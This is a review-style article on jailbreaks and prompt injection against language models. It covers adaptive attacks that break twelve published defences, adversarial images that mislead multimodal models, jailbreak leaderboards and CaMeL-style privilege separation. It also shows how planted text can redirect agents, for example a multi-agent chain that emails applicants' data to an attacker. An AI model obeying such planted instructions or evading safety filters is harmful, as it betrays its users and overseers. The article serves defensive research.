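Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to comply anyway. The user controls the whole message and has nobody to hide it from. In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguished a malicious user from a malicious third party, and noted that the third party may have to work under stricter limits.

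The two attacks also do different kinds of damage. Jailbreaks mostly threaten the public, whereas prompt injection threatens a particular user, who may lose private data or find that the agent has sent emails in their name. Let *M* be the model and *J* a judgement of whether a reply is harmful (1) or not (0). The two attackers then solve

$$\text{jailbreak:}\;\;\max_{x}\,P\big(J(x,M(x))=1\big)\qquad\quad\text{injection:}\;\;\max_{d}\,P\big(M(u,d)\text{ takes action }a\big)$$

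A jailbreaker chooses the entire input *x*. An injector wants the agent to take a particular action *a*, but chooses only the planted data *d* and cannot change the user's request *u*. Neither threat model includes a perturbation budget.

### Why these problems are harder to define and measure

Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer for an image classifier, so it is not an attack. Researchers therefore needed a limit on changes to the image, such as ε, to keep the correct label fixed. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because instructions for making a weapon are unacceptable whatever the user typed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that without such a limit researchers have no simple standard task on which to compare defences. Some threat models for language models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacking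 an image classifier trivial.

Text is also harder to search than images. An attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can only change text by swapping whole tokens, so a gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a change. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. Many successful attacks also work through meaning, such as role-play or persuasion over several messages, and these are hard to optimise automatically.

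Even counting successes is difficult. A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to an attacker. Attackers can also fool the judge. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every harmful reply the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can be sure of repeating an earlier test.

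Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, conclude that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress. Their case is strongest for jailbreaks. They acknowledge that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly, for example by checking whether an agent sent an email. They also discuss the objection that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when the danger is clear, but want scientific work to concentrate on smaller problems with exact definitions. One such problem could limit the attacker to a fixed number of added words.

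### From images to text in 2023

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether existing attacks on text could make chatbots produce toxic phrases. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens. The better of two attacks succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output.

The attacks' failure against Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built tests they knew had a solution. They used brute force to find short texts that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a particular rare word, and then tested whether the attacks could find any text that did the same. The better attack solved 11.1 per cent of these tests, and only 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

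Some chatbots also accepted images, whose pixels an attacker can adjust gradually. Carlini and colleagues ran PGD on the images given to four such openly available models and got toxic output every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed against text-only chatbots too.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) combined gradients with trial and error to find a string of tokens that an attacker could add to many requests. It worked for 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna. They then used open models as surrogates and tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots. Success rates were as high as 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent for PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent for Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna had been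 trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Papernot and colleagues had built their surrogates in the same way in 2016, by training them on the target's answers.

These rates apply to the chatbots of 2023. The method never became as dependable for text as PGD is for images. With its standard settings, it evaluates the model 256,000 times to optimise 20 tokens, and skilled people often did better by hand.

### Images that deployed models misread

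Attacks on images remained easier, and by 2026 they worked on commercial systems whose weights the attacker had never seen. Zhang and colleagues used public models to compute images that such systems would misread. The systems answered according to what they took the pictures to show, so the attack did not need to break their rules or plant instructions. In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six models whether each event was real. The share of answers calling the events fake ranged from 37.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. In another, they altered a photograph of an acne medicine that causes birth defects so that models would take it for a prenatal supplement. Five of six models called it safe in pregnancy in every answer.

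In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who needed a change that people would not notice. Zhang and colleagues describe a plausible one, who alters a photograph on social media so that a chatbot asked to check it gives a wrong answer. The attack works only if the user still sees the original scene. The chatbot's answer then makes a false claim about that scene more believable.

To test the limits of such attacks, the researchers imagined an attacker who could show the model one picture and the user another. Even this attacker could not make a model with access to the news answer "who died today?" with the name of a living person, because no picture would make that an honest answer. Real attacks achieve less than this imagined one. When the researchers altered photographs of ten public figures to resemble one another, four models failed to recognise the right person in 84 to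 96 per cent of cases, but named the attacker's choice in only 22 to 54 per cent. Images with prominent text, such as the medicine box, needed a budget of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale instead of the usual 8, because the models could read the text. An attentive user might notice the changes, particularly in a large image, or see that a long answer describes the wrong object.

Attacks that make a model misrecognise a picture transfer between models much more reliably than images designed to jailbreak a model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to low-level visual features that different models share. The 100 per cent success rate in 2023 came from white-box attacks, so it isn't evidence that an image can jailbreak a model the attacker cannot inspect.

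### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

By 2025, researchers had published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, usually reporting that attacks almost never succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed attacks tailored to each of twelve such defences.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for attempts that came closer to working. The third was a search program in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts so far. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best against each defence, and used gradients only once because they found them unreliable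 for text.

They used the search program to test eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading data that may contain planted instructions. For seven of the eight, the table compares the benchmark's standard attack with the search program, which was allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

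| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
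| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent a second time with a different request) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search-based attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. A designer who tested only with the standard attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half.

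The eighth defence, Meta SecAlign, is a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Attacks on it had a reported success rate of 2 per cent, which the search raised to 96 per cent. The four defences tested on other benchmarks did no better. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, succeeded every time. Its designers had trained the model on a collection of attacks made in advance, whereas Mądry and colleagues had obtained lasting robustness for images only by computing new attacks throughout training.

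The defence MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing what its second request is. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks got past MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker had its paper and code. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows how a defence works, so MELON should be judged by the 95 per cent figure.

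Between them, the human competitors beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted. The program succeeded in 69 per cent of those 29. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try a scenario that the program attacked in a single run. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. Most individual submissions failed. At most 2.4 per cent of those against MELON worked on any model, so an attacker limited to one attempt would rarely have succeeded.

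Nasr and colleagues write that adaptive testing of these defences is "strictly *worse*" than it was for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Designers often reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence. The comparison with the earlier period is hard to verify. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences for variety, so the results don't give a failure rate for the field, and hardly any of the image defences that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack either. But standard attacks on text are often weak even against undefended models, whereas standard gradient attacks on images were strong against them, so surviving a standard attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than it was for an image classifier.

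### Layered safeguards

Companies now often add checks on a model's inputs and outputs. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get through, the same as with one check.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the effect of individual safeguards against a simulated attacker. The attacker succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no safeguards and 3 per cent of the time with a guard model, a separate language model that screens for harmful requests. Five of the six safeguards that did not use a guard model made no clear difference. If these safeguards were combined, most of the protection would therefore come from the guard model.

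The order of the layers matters too. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early design in which a classifier decided which requests were risky enough to need a defence. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, which then went to the model with no protection. The final design instead has the model reread each answer outside the conversation that produced it. The researchers used a different model to score the attacks, which avoids having a defence that resembles its judge.

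Anthropic's system also uses a lightweight first check, but sets it to err on the side of raising an alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain that the first classifier passes about a tenth of traffic to a stronger one instead of refusing it, so a false alarm only uses some extra computation. The classifiers read each answer together with the question, because attackers had beaten an earlier version by getting the model to answer in a disguised form that looked harmless on its own. In the final system, the first stage needs very little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The system flags 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the original classifiers.

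Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is much stronger evidence than testing against old attacks, but it doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. The paid testing had also found none in an intermediate version, but experts outside that programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

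Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models less. This erodes a protection designers had hoped for, that complicated jailbreaks would make a model less useful to the attacker. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. One automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded safety classifiers almost perfectly with hardly any loss of performance.

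The quality of safeguards varies greatly between companies. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models on requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report trying 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen with expert guidance. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

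| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6 to 77 per cent for Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent for Gemini. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but much more efficiently. The zero scores are less informative, because the test excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues present their standard as a minimum, much as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack.

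### Limiting what planted text can do

Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, the similar attack on databases. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives as one reason that a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text, while a database can keep them apart. Designers can instead assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and build the system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

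CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but never the outside data. A quarantined model reads the data but cannot use tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Ana's address in the notes of a meeting and send her a summary. The privileged model first writes a short program:

1. Open the notes.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise them.
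3. Have the quarantined model find Ana's address in them.
4. Email the summary to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The privileged model refers to the summary and the address only by name and never sees what they contain. If somebody has planted an instruction in the notes to forward the user's whole inbox, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it cannot add a step to the program.

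It could still return the attacker's address in step 3. CaMeL therefore also labels every value with its origin and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call. A policy could forbid sending private notes to an address that came from an untrusted document. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the pair of models as protection against an attacker changing the agent's steps, and the labels as protection against an attacker misusing the data that passes through those steps.

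*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the first guarantee precisely. The user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, fix a plan in advance. Outside data can influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but cannot add new ones. Like a certificate for an image classifier, this guarantee holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided the interpreter works correctly. The guarantee does not make the summary true or protect against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose request the system trusts.

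This explains why Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests. In most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail, because the agent plans before it reads anything an attacker could have written. They cautioned that such defences suit only some tasks. An agent asked to carry out the instructions in an email cannot plan its steps without reading the email. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) gives the example of a programming agent that needs to read bug reports, any of which might contain planted instructions. It proposes letting the privileged model see outside data only if they belong to a few carefully chosen types. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a related system, FIDES, has an option to let through yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, because an attacker can do only limited damage with them.

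How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the tasks and the model. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. With the rival defence, the agent completed 59, but a few attacks succeeded. On a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for data it has never seen, and stronger models do this better. The researchers also had to give it an exact description of what each tool returns.

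Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for everything that might appear, such as a request to accept cookies. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

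An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website. They also used gradients to alter the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model reported the wrong place to click, an adversarial example in the original sense. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues had found the same limit in ordinary software in 2015, showing that attackers could do damage using only a program's permitted jumps. Labels and policies help less here than with email, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

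Combining protected agents can also undo the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first reads a database of job applicants, the second summarises the results, and the third sends the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the second included it in its message to the third. The third treated that message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

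Their remedy splits each message between agents into two parts, an instruction that may not depend on any outside data and a set of values that is withheld from the receiving agent's privileged model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two-part messages. The benchmark's attacks were not adaptive, and they never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the zero on its own is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had passed from one agent to another as an instruction, which the new design rules out. *SPA* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents with a memory, where text saved during one request could act as an instruction during a later one. It keeps the labels attached to whatever the agent stores.
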